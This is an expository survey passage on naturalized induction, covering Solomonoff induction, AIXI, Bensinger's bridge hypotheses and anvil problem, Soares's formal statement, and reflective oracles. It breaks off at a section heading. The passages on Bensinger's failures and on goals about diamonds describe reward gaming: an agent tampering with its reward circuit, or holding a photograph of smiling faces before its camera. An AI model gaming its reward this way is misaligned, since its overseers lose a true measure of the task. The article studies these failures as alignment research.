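# Naturalized induction: how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, from 2014 to 2026

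## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: learning about a world from outside it

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that physically contains it. A robot, for example, has beliefs about the objects around it, and those beliefs are states of a computer inside its casing. If the robot opens the casing and pushes a screwdriver through the circuit board, it will stop thinking. To foresee this, it needs a belief that connects the board with its own reasoning. Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the two standard mathematical theories of ideal learning, cannot represent such a belief because they place the reasoner outside the world. In these theories, a screwdriver can affect the robot's reasoning only by changing what its camera shows next.

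Both theories are mathematically precise, though, and researchers have proved theorems about them. So most proposals for naturalized induction start from one of them and try to place the reasoner inside the world it is learning about.

### Solomonoff's prediction task

Ray Solomonoff set out his theory of induction in 1964. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restates the task as a turn-based game between a reasoner and an environment, which can be any computer program that prints bits. On each turn, the reasoner states the probability that the next bit will be 1, and the environment then emits the bit. The reasoner's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. In base 2, the penalty is 1 if that probability was 50% and nearly 7 if it was 1%.

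To do well against all such programs the reasoner needs starting weights for them. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run every program. A program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is also the chance of typing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$, counting only the bits that $U$ has read by the time it has printed $x$:

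$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation. After the reasoner has seen $x$, its probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. This division amounts to deleting every program whose output disagrees with the data and rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to one.

Take a toy reasoner that has only four programs to consider, and let it see a 0 and then a 1.

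| Program | Output | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 0 | Share after 01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/9 | 4/7 | deleted |
| B | 0101… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/9 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| C | 011011… | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| D | 1111… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/9 | deleted | deleted |

Only D begins with 1, so the toy reasoner initially gives a 1 probability 2/9. The first bit is 0, which rules out D. B and C both have 1 as their second bit and together hold 3/7 of the remaining weight, so the probability of a 1 is now 3/7. The second bit is 1, which rules out A, the shortest and most heavily weighted program. B and C keep their original weights, in a ratio of two to one. B's third bit is 0 and C's is 1, so the reasoner gives a third bit of 1 probability 1/3.

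Solomonoff induction can also handle random events. One short program copies the input bits that follow it to its output, so it can account for any run of coin tosses using one extra input bit per toss. Each extra bit halves the weight the program gives the run, just as each toss halves the run's probability.

Later work returns to the fact that $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why the theory allows this loss. No program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, but a program can list all the semimeasures that are computable from below, meaning that longer runs give better lower estimates. A weighted mixture of everything on that list is itself on the list, and Solomonoff's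 $M$ is such a mixture.

### What the convergence theorem needs

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these forecasts approach the true probabilities in any computable world. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over bit strings and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. In the form that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives, the theorem is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+c$$

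Here $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before turn $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over what the true world might produce, and $c$ is a constant. If the laws of a world take 1,000 bits to write down, the expected squared errors over all turns sum to at most about 347, plus $c$. Because this sum is finite, the expected errors shrink to zero and the forecasts approach the true probabilities.

The proof rests on the inequality $M(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$, which holds because $M$ is a mixture that includes $\mu$ with some weight $w$ and its other terms are nonnegative. Taking logarithms shows that the reasoner's total penalty on any string is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ more than that of someone who knew $\mu$ from the start. If $w=2^{-n}$, the excess is at most $n$ units, however long the string is. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) calls the inequality universality,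 or dominance, and treats it as the key to the convergence results.

If $w$ is zero, the bound is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The condition that $w$ be positive, so that the true world is among the hypotheses, is called realizability, or a grain of truth. Without it, the toy reasoner can fail. If the bits had been 0, 0, 1, the second 0 would have left only program A, the reasoner would have predicted with certainty that the third bit was 0, and the 1 would have eliminated its last hypothesis.

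Some program prints any given finite string, so no finite amount of data can rule out every program in the full universal prior. The prior still doesn't cover every possible world. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct a world that defeats a given predictor. At each step, the world outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never does better than a coin toss. If the predictor is computable, so is this world, and therefore no computable predictor converges on every computable world. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this result because it is uncomputable. The world constructed to defeat it is then uncomputable too, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which covers only computable worlds, doesn't apply to it.

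The escape doesn't help a reasoner inside the world. A world that contains Solomonoff's predictor contains an uncomputable process, and a prior over computable worlds gives such a world no weight. Reflective oracles, from 2015, are one attempt to close this gap. Realizability is sufficient for learning but not strictly necessary. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that $M$ can converge, in a weaker sense, on some uncomputable distributions, such as a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, but this doesn't guarantee convergence in worlds that contain the reasoner.

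### AIXI and its two channels

Solomonoff's reasoner only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions. In cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. AIXI is the agent that chooses

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

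The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment. It takes the actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$ and returns the percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and go on to produce the imagined future ones, so it both applies the universal prior and carries out the deletions. The bracket is the reward from now until the horizon $m$, the last cycle the agent plans for. The alternating sums and maxima describe planning. Each sum over $e$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum over $a$ assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. The "arg max" at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

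The theorems about prediction do not fully apply to agents that act. Hutter describes two worlds that differ only in what the first action does. In one, action 0 brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle and action 1 never brings any reward. In the other, the effects are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because nothing it sees before acting distinguishes them. Hutter instead proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

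The formula also depends on an assumption about how the agent and the world interact. Hutter models them as two machines. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, another carries percepts back, and each machine has a work tape that the other cannot access. Soares compares the action and percept tapes to two slits in an otherwise unbroken wall. An agent designed this way is called Cartesian, or dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and the wall is called the Cartesian boundary.

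The wall between agent and environment involves two assumptions. First, the environment affects the agent only through percepts. AIXI can consider a program $q$ in which poking the circuit board leads to zero reward from then on, but none in which poking it interferes with the calculation of AIXI's formula. Second, $q$ takes actions as free inputs and doesn't have to explain them, so nothing AIXI learns about circuit boards helps it predict its own actions. Hutter's open questions included the option of putting the agent's actions under the universal distribution along with its percepts. Other researchers developed that idea two decades later.

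Hutter also saw that learning from scratch is a problem for robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop, with no time to learn that it should have recharged. He answered that such a robot must have some survival skills built in, as animals do. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't change the theory, which still represents death as a run of zero rewards given to an agent that goes on computing.

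### Uncomputable ideals and AIXItl

No program computes $M$. One can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever one of them prints $x$. The running total approaches $M(x)$ from below, but no one can tell how close it is. Forecasts are harder to compute because each is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall at any time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, determined how uncomputable the different versions are and were the first to show that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. AIXI has the same difficulty because it plans with the same weights.

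Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of candidate policies. A candidate is a program that in each cycle outputs an action together with an estimate of the future reward it will earn. AIXItl proceeds as follows:

1. It searches all proofs of a fixed length and keeps the candidates that provably never overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior.
2. It discards candidates longer than $l$ bits.
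3. In every cycle it runs the rest for at most $t$ steps each, and sets the estimate of any that fails to finish to zero.
4. It carries out the action that comes with the highest estimate.

By these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as every candidate within the limits that has such a proof. Each cycle takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$, on top of the initial search through proofs. For policies of only 100 bits, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Hutter's article separately defines a prior that limits the environment programs, and Soares later argued that a reasoner limited in that way assigns zero probability to its own existence.

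### Whether the ideal is worth having

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems, and later proposals for embedded agents mostly accept it as a model to imitate. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, doubts that it sets a standard. He reasons that a universal predictor should learn every computable pattern and be a method someone could carry out, but Putnam's argument rules out having both. Solomonoff's forecasts can be approximated, but the user has to decide when to stop refining them and settle on a number. If a program makes that decision, the resulting method is computable and is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable pattern.

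Sterkenburg adds that if one gives up on computability anyway, there is no reason to use semimeasures, because a plain mixture of all computable distributions is just as reliable in computable worlds and does not leak probability. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, strengthened this suggestion in August 2026 with *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*. The paper proves that a program can approximate such a mixture in the limit, contrary to an earlier conjecture by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik.

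Sterkenburg's most damaging point is that any computable predictor, however bad, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction relative to some universal machine. One can design the machine so that, within suitable limits on program length and running time, it emulates only that predictor. The thesis in the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) would then be true of any predicting program. Sterkenburg thinks that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to no more than "include as many hypotheses as you can", and that designers would do better to ask what their method assumes about the data.

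Much here depends on the choice of the universal machine $U$. *Realism about the external world* (2026) proposes to count as predictions of the theory only what holds for every universal machine. This works for long-run prediction, because the convergence theorem holds for all of them, but not for a given finite string, since two machines can assign it probabilities in any ratio. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the weights. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that mixtures over all universal machines form the same class of priors as the individual machines do. When the agent also acts, a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

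The best reply to Sterkenburg gives up the claim that the ideal is a guide to building predictors. Young defends the ideal as a way to understand a problem by first asking how one would solve it with unlimited computing power. Hutter likewise considers reducing a vague problem to a computational one to be progress. This reply is stronger for naturalized induction than for machine learning. AIXI fails in the case of the robot with the screwdriver for every choice of $U$, even with unlimited computing power, so the fault must lie in how the theory sets up the problem, and one needs the idealized theory to see that.

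It is less clear that the repaired theory should be the same kind of ideal, one that assumes unlimited computing power. That assumption is harmless when the reasoner is outside the world. When the reasoner is inside, it may leave out part of the problem because, as Soares points out, Solomonoff's method works by being larger than the environment it predicts, which is impossible for a part of that environment.

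## The problem as posed between 2012 and 2015

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) gave the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that run inside their own environment. The measure is defined in two steps. The first step moves the agent's program and memory into the environment. On each turn the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it runs, so the environment can alter or destroy the agent. An outside computer of unlimited power still performs the agent's computations, as it does for AIXI. The second step removes that computer and has the environment perform the computations too, so the agent can compute only as fast as the physics around it allows.

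The final definition is short. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ whatever occupies the agent's place at step $t$. The best agent is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each step counts. The limit $\tilde l$ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no actions or percepts.

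Orseau and Ring illustrate it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed local rules. The agent is a square of cells, and $u$ is 1 for as long as one pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can come from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial pattern may have to detect and avoid them. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a square whose heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step has a value of about 0.82, and one with a 50% chance has a value of 1/3.

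Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considered the model still basically Cartesian, because Orseau and Ring also picture the environment as a Turing machine with a special tape for the agent. This seems too harsh, since the environment uses that tape like any other part of its memory, and in the cellular automaton the agent can drift away from its original cells.

Soares's better reason for finding the model insufficient was that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so we learn little from the model about how to arrive at them. The 90% and the 50% in the example come from $\rho$, and someone must supply $\rho$ before the model can rank any agents. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. They suggested starting from a universal distribution and biasing it with whatever people know about the world. The choice matters a great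 deal, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent nothing and every other agent the maximum. Programmers can use the formula to choose a program once they know what to believe, but naturalized induction is about how the program itself should form beliefs.

MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the model in work presented in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), and called it a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework. They also found a difficulty with agents that see their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Such an agent has to reason about reasoners like itself, and in their logical model one naive way of doing so lets the agent put off an important task forever.

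### Bridge hypotheses

Between 2013 and March 2014, Rob Bensinger explained the problem to a wider audience in five posts on the discussion site LessWrong, drawing heavily on Yudkowsky's arguments. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020), the page that collects the posts, describes the goal as an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its inputs and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes exist.

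The posts begin with a gap between theories and data. A theory of atoms gives the positions of atoms, but a camera records pixel values. To test the theory against the camera's data, a reasoner needs a rule that connects the two. Bensinger calls this a bridge rule, or a bridge hypothesis if the reasoner assigns it a probability and can revise it.

His example is an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which receives the colors cyan, magenta and yellow in groups of four and has to predict the next group. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and gray tiles, and that each tile changes according to the tiles directly above, below and beside it. It believes that it is the black tile in the center and that the four colors in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Under hypothesis A, cyan stands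 for black, yellow for white and magenta for gray, which gives Cai this history:

| Moment | Colors | South | West | North | East |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CYYM | black | white | white | gray |
| 2 | CYYY | black | white | white | white |
| 3 | CYCM | black | white | black | gray |
| 4 | CYYY | black | white | white | white |

Moments 2 and 4 look the same to Cai. Its forecast for moment 5 therefore depends on the corner tiles, which it can't see and must infer from the laws of its world.

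Hypothesis A combines a simple bridge with complicated laws, while Hypothesis B fits the same sixteen colors with a more complicated bridge and much simpler laws. Nothing Cai has seen favors either one, but they predict different colors later, so Cai's expectations depend on how its prior trades complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. Both extremes lead to errors. If the prior doesn't penalize complicated bridges, Cai can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. If Cai accepts only the simplest bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. Bensinger offered no formula for the trade-off. The penalty on bridge rules under a simplicity prior comes up again with infra-Bayesian physicalism.

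A reasoner also needs bridges to its own hardware. Suppose an AI examines its circuits under a microscope and finds transistors with positive or negative voltages. It still has to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its memory. The designers could build in the answer as an axiom, but they would need to be certain about the physics, and the axiom would become false if the hardware changed.

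Solomonoff induction has a built-in bridge of this kind. In every hypothesis, the reasoner's next input is the next bit that the environment program prints. This connection stays the same however complicated the program is, so no hypothesis describes damage to the reasoner's circuits that changes how it perceives or thinks.

Some separation between a reasoner's data and its theories is still useful. In 1976 a story-writing program called TALE-SPIN, which treated gravity as a character, produced a story in which an ant fell into a river and a friend rescued it. Gravity had pulled the ant in, so gravity was in the river too, and it drowned because it had no friends and couldn't swim. Bensinger wanted a reasoner that avoids this kind of confusion and can still learn that its perceptions are physical events.

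### The anvil problem

The fixed bridge becomes dangerous when the reasoner can act. Bensinger imagines that engineers with unlimited computing power build AIXI, reward it for scientific discoveries and eventually let it choose what to test. One of its tests is to drop an anvil on itself. Every program it consulted when comparing its options predicted what it would perceive after the anvil landed, and none described the anvil destroying the machine making the comparison.

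Bensinger argued that letting the environment programs halt, so that the percepts can stop, wouldn't solve the problem, because an instruction to halt takes extra bits. Before the anvil falls, a program that will halt afterwards fits the data no better than a shorter one that keeps going, so the shorter one has more weight.

Many years later, Cole Wyeth corrected part of this argument in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger 2014), the last of the five posts. The universal prior already includes programs that stop printing, so standard AIXI gives some weight to histories that end, and Wyeth thinks such an ending could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. AIXI can therefore represent the end of its percepts, but not the reason for it, which is that the anvil has crushed the computer on which AIXI runs.

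Bensinger described two related failures. Once an agent that works for a reward signal understands its reward circuit, it will prefer tampering with the circuit to doing the task. And an agent that doesn't recognize that its hardware produces its thinking has no good way to predict how new hardware would improve that thinking.

### Learning about fragility from data

Most of the replies to Bensinger argued that an agent might learn from experience that it is fragile. Bensinger anticipated this and wrote the post as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes giving AIXI sensors that report on its own memory and teaching it in a safe place before it encounters hazards such as anvils.

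Xia also suggests punishing AIXI whenever it does something risky. In LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, a copy of the dialogue, Bensinger answers that AIXI would then learn what its programmers consider deadly, which isn't always what is deadly, and would ignore any threat that it expected them to miss. It would also learn to fear only small, brief punishments, so it could still decide to jump off a cliff if it suspected that a large reward lay at the bottom.

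The commenters had stronger examples. itaibn0 imagined an AIXI running on several machines that share data from different cities. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI loses its ability to sense and act in that city. It could learn this pattern from a few losses and then protect the remaining machines. matheist imagined several copies of AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, in one room, each able to read the others' inputs. If an anvil hits one copy and its inputs turn to garbage, the others have evidence about what an anvil would do to them. A third commenter objected that the surviving copies' own inputs have never stopped, so each sees the accident as just another observation.

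One of the AIXI researchers who read Bensinger's drafts questioned whether death needs special treatment. For an agent that only wants reward, the researcher argued, being dead is no different from seeing a black screen and receiving the worst reward forever, which AIXI can already consider. An agent that has never seen an anvil do damage may still drop one on itself, but so may a child. The commenter Cyan made the same comparison, writing that Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without parental supervision.

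Bensinger answered that a child and AIXI make the mistake for different reasons. The child lacks data, and more data will help, but AIXI starts from a biased prior that leaves out the hypotheses it needs or gives them too little weight, so it may keep making mistakes however much data it gets. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

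The disagreement was then about which programs are shorter. Cyan expected AIXI to favor naturalistic programs after enough experience, because a program in which AIXI's percepts continue after its computer is destroyed needs extra bits to make an exception for one lump of matter. But itaibn0 pointed out that every program to which AIXI gives serious weight already singles out that lump, since it has to produce AIXI's percepts and apply AIXI's actions there. Neither had a proof. The answer could also depend on the choice of universal machine, as the answers to many questions about finite data do.

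Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to Wyeth, he thinks AIXI would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person sees their own hand while writing. The model would cover all of AIXI's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its decisions.

The objectors have the stronger case about anvils. Partial damage is evidence about total damage, and AIXI has hypotheses in which its rewards drop to zero for good. But in all their examples, the damage affects what the agent senses or what its limbs can do. Hutter's reply makes an exception for the part of the machine that makes the decisions. A Cartesian theory has the most trouble with that part, and Wyeth later built a better example around it.

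### MIRI's formal statement

Naturalized induction became part of MIRI's research agenda in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, placed it under the heading of realistic world-models and used the history of chess to explain why they wanted a formal statement before any practical method. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine would play, by searching the tree of all possible moves and working backwards from the end of the game. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the concept of this ideal search it would have been hard to design a good chess program or to trust one.

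The agenda calls for a comparable description of the problem that an embedded reasoner faces. Soares gave the details in the report introduced earlier. MIRI announced that report in *New report* on January 22, 2015, as the fifth of six supporting the agenda.

Soares begins by turning Solomonoff's task into a formula for scoring predictors. Let $q$ be an environment program, $q_t$ the bit it prints on turn $t$, and $T_q$ the last turn on which it prints anything, which may be infinite. Let $A_t$ be the probability that algorithm $A$ gives to a 1 on turn $t$. Its score in that environment is

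$$S_q(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{T_q}\big[q_t\log A_t+(1-q_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

This is the logarithmic penalty from Solomonoff's game with its sign reversed, added up over all turns. An algorithm that gives a 1 probability 1/2 and then 1/4, and sees a 1 and then a 0, scores $\log_2(1/2)+\log_2(3/4)$, or about −1.4. A perfect predictor scores zero. The overall score is a weighted sum over all environments:

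$$SI(A)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,S_q(A)$$

The sum may be infinite, but Soares still considers it useful for comparing algorithms. It also shows that a formal statement of an induction problem requires a set of environments and a score and weight for each one. Soares found that nobody could yet supply any of these for a reasoner inside its world.

Soares began with the set of environments. Solomonoff could use every program, but almost none of them contain the algorithm being evaluated, and it makes little sense to ask how a reasoner would do in a world where it doesn't exist. Restricting the sum to programs that embed the algorithm would require an exact definition of embedding, which no one had. The set also has to include the real world. Known physics appears to be computable to any finite precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and he didn't want a definition of ideal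 learning that assumes current physics is right.

The scoring rule raises a different problem. Solomonoff's game rewards a reasoner for predicting the next bit, and the reasoner can't change which bits arrive. An embedded reasoner could build new sensors, and it isn't clear whether it should get credit for that. It could also make its surroundings easier to predict, for example by covering its camera, which would earn it an excellent score under Solomonoff's rule. The environment can also change the reasoner, so the boundary between the two may move during the test.

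Simpler worlds should presumably still get more weight. For programs, simplicity is length in bits. If the possible realities are not programs, a different measure of simplicity is needed.

### A reasoner that rules out its own world

Solomonoff's reasoner runs every possible world, which no part of a world can do. Soares briefly argues that considering only small worlds doesn't solve the problem. An inductor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn has to run all of them to make a forecast, which takes more than $t$ steps. If $t$ is 1,000 and just two programs use all their time, the inductor already needs 2,000. The universe that contains the inductor has to carry out those steps, so it also needs more than $t$ steps per turn. The inductor has excluded every program that slow, so it gives probability zero to its own existence.

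Soares cites AIXItl as an inductor of this kind, although its limits apply to policies, not environments. The argument is only a sketch, and it rules out only a complete simulation of the reasoner's world. A faster program might still describe that world approximately, and people often manage with approximate descriptions. However, Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover a world with zero weight, so it can't guarantee that the reasoner's predictions will converge.

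An embedded reasoner thus has to form beliefs about worlds that it can't compute, which is a case of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein explain the idea with a box that contains a contraption of levers and ramps. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly which contraption is in the box may still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it believes. Soares wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed yet.

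### The Heating Up game

Hutter's version of the task adds actions and rewards, and it too comes with a scoring formula, which Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007 as a universal measure of intelligence:

$$LH(A)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,R_q(A)$$

$R_q(A)$ is the total reward agent $A$ collects in environment $q$, and the sum covers only environments where this total always lies between 0 and 1. Apart from minor quibbles, AIXI is the agent with the highest score.

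Soares invented a game that Legg and Hutter's formula can't include. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent has to do a very long calculation to find out how to perform X. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's reward is 0 if it overheats, and otherwise 1 for P and 10 for X. In the formula, the environment receives only the agent's actions and can't detect how much computation the agent did to choose them, so no environment $q$ corresponds to this game.

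Scoring an agent in this game requires an account of what it could have done, for example whether it could have found X without overheating. AIXI can test any action by feeding it into an environment program, because the program accepts actions as free inputs. A program for a world that contains the agent has no such input. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent will take exactly one action, and the runs in which it takes a different one never happen. Comparing its options therefore requires a theory of counterfactuals that assigns definite outcomes to these impossible runs.

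In an online discussion of the report, a reader named benjyhirsch suggested giving the agent heat sensors so that it could learn from experience which actions make it hot. Soares granted that a high-scoring agent might then succeed, but doubted that AIXItl would, because it can't consider doing less computation for a few steps. He mainly replied that the game is only one example of what the formula leaves out. Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates agents under an assumption that the game violates, and nobody had defined a measure that would apply instead.

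Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the game a "not very good" example. If a practical approximation of AIXI can control which calculations its hardware performs, it will learn how they affect the temperature in the same way it learns anything else about its actions. Without that control, the game is unfair, though the agent can still learn to predict that it will overheat.

Wyeth proposes a better version in which overheating makes the hardware carry out decisions that the agent didn't intend. AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them. In a simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A naive AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

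Wyeth is right about the game as Soares described it, since heat is a fact about the world that an agent can observe. The radiation robot is a clearer case of something AIXI can't learn, and agents whose surroundings corrupt their actions became a separate topic of research between 2023 and 2025. Wyeth shows that an agent could learn to handle the heat, but Soares's point about scoring still holds, because a general measure of success needs an account of the agent's options. Wyeth also thinks that MIRI set a very demanding goal, because a complete theory of bounded embedded agents would come close to a design for superintelligence.

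### Goals about diamonds

Soares's last complaint about Hutter's task would apply even if the agent really were separate from its environment. Rewards in that task are part of what the agent perceives, and most goals are about something else. Suppose an agent's input is a video feed and it earns rewards whenever smiling faces appear. A very capable agent could put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. Better sensors only make cheating harder. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillating circuit had instead produced one that used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

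The alternative is to score what happens in the world. Soares picks the goal of making diamond, which seems as objective as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The evaluator has a complete record of the world, but it consists of a program and a list of actions and observations, and nothing in the program is labeled "carbon". Finding the atoms in the program is the problem of ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a theory or goal refers to. The problem gets harder if the true physics has no atoms at the bottom level. A quantum model of a diamond should contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and have many borderline cases.

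A commenter on Bensinger's post, jimrandomh, argued that an agent whose goals refer to its model of the world can find itself in that model. This would remove the problem of self-knowledge and leave only the choice of goals. Others replied that they had no idea how to write a program that finds a copy of itself in an arbitrary model.

The other reader, benjyhirsch, pointed out that an agent has access only to its observations, so one may as well define its goals as a function of them. Soares agreed that such a function exists. For the diamond goal, however, the function would have to infer the state of the world from the observations, predict what the agent will do and count the diamonds, and a program that can do this is already most of a general AI.

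### Six tests for a solution

Soares's report contains six requirements for solving naturalized induction and the problem of acting from inside the world. The first three are the report's open questions, and the other three come from its remarks on size, counterfactuals and goals. MIRI did not compile this list itself.

1. **Environments.** A solution must define which possible worlds embed a given agent, and the real world must be among them even if current physics is wrong.
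2. **Scoring.** It must define success at learning for an agent that can change its sensors and surroundings and that its surroundings can change.
3. **Simplicity.** It needs a prior over possible realities that favors simple ones. If it uses bridge hypotheses, the prior has to cover them as well.
4. **Size.** The agent must be able to reason about a world too large for it to compute, without giving that world probability zero.
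5. **Location and options.** The theory must pick out the agent within a world that has no marked boundary around it, and define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.
6. **Goals.** It must allow goals about the world itself, such as the amount of diamond in it, and find the objects of those goals in whatever model of the world the agent has learned.

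## Reflective oracles and logical induction, 2015 to 2016

An agent in the real world has to reason about things that are as hard to compute as itself, such as other agents, copies of its own program and its own later self. Between 2015 and 2016, MIRI researchers and their collaborators worked out two ways to do this. Reflective oracles let a reasoner with the unlimited computing power of Solomonoff induction and AIXI consider worlds that contain other reasoners as powerful as itself. Logical induction describes how a reasoner without unlimited computing power should assign probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't had time to finish.

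### Why AIXI has no hypothesis with another AIXI in it

AIXI's hypotheses are ordinary programs, and no ordinary program computes AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes a world in which a second AIXI makes decisions. Similarly, no hypothesis of a Solomonoff inductor describes a world that contains the inductor.

Giving the hypotheses more power doesn't help. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that Solomonoff induction has to get a next bit from every hypothesis without getting stuck on the ones that run forever. This requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. But a halting oracle only works for programs that don't use one themselves. If the hypotheses can use a halting oracle, the reasoner needs a stronger oracle that they can't use, so the reasoner is always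 more powerful than the worlds it considers.

The same trouble arises in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They can't both predict correctly by some other method either, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

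Game theory gets around this by letting players randomize. If each shows heads half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. But a game-theoretic description starts with a list of the players, and the physical world has no such list. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted a theory that treats an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, just as it would treat a rock.

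### An oracle that may answer at random

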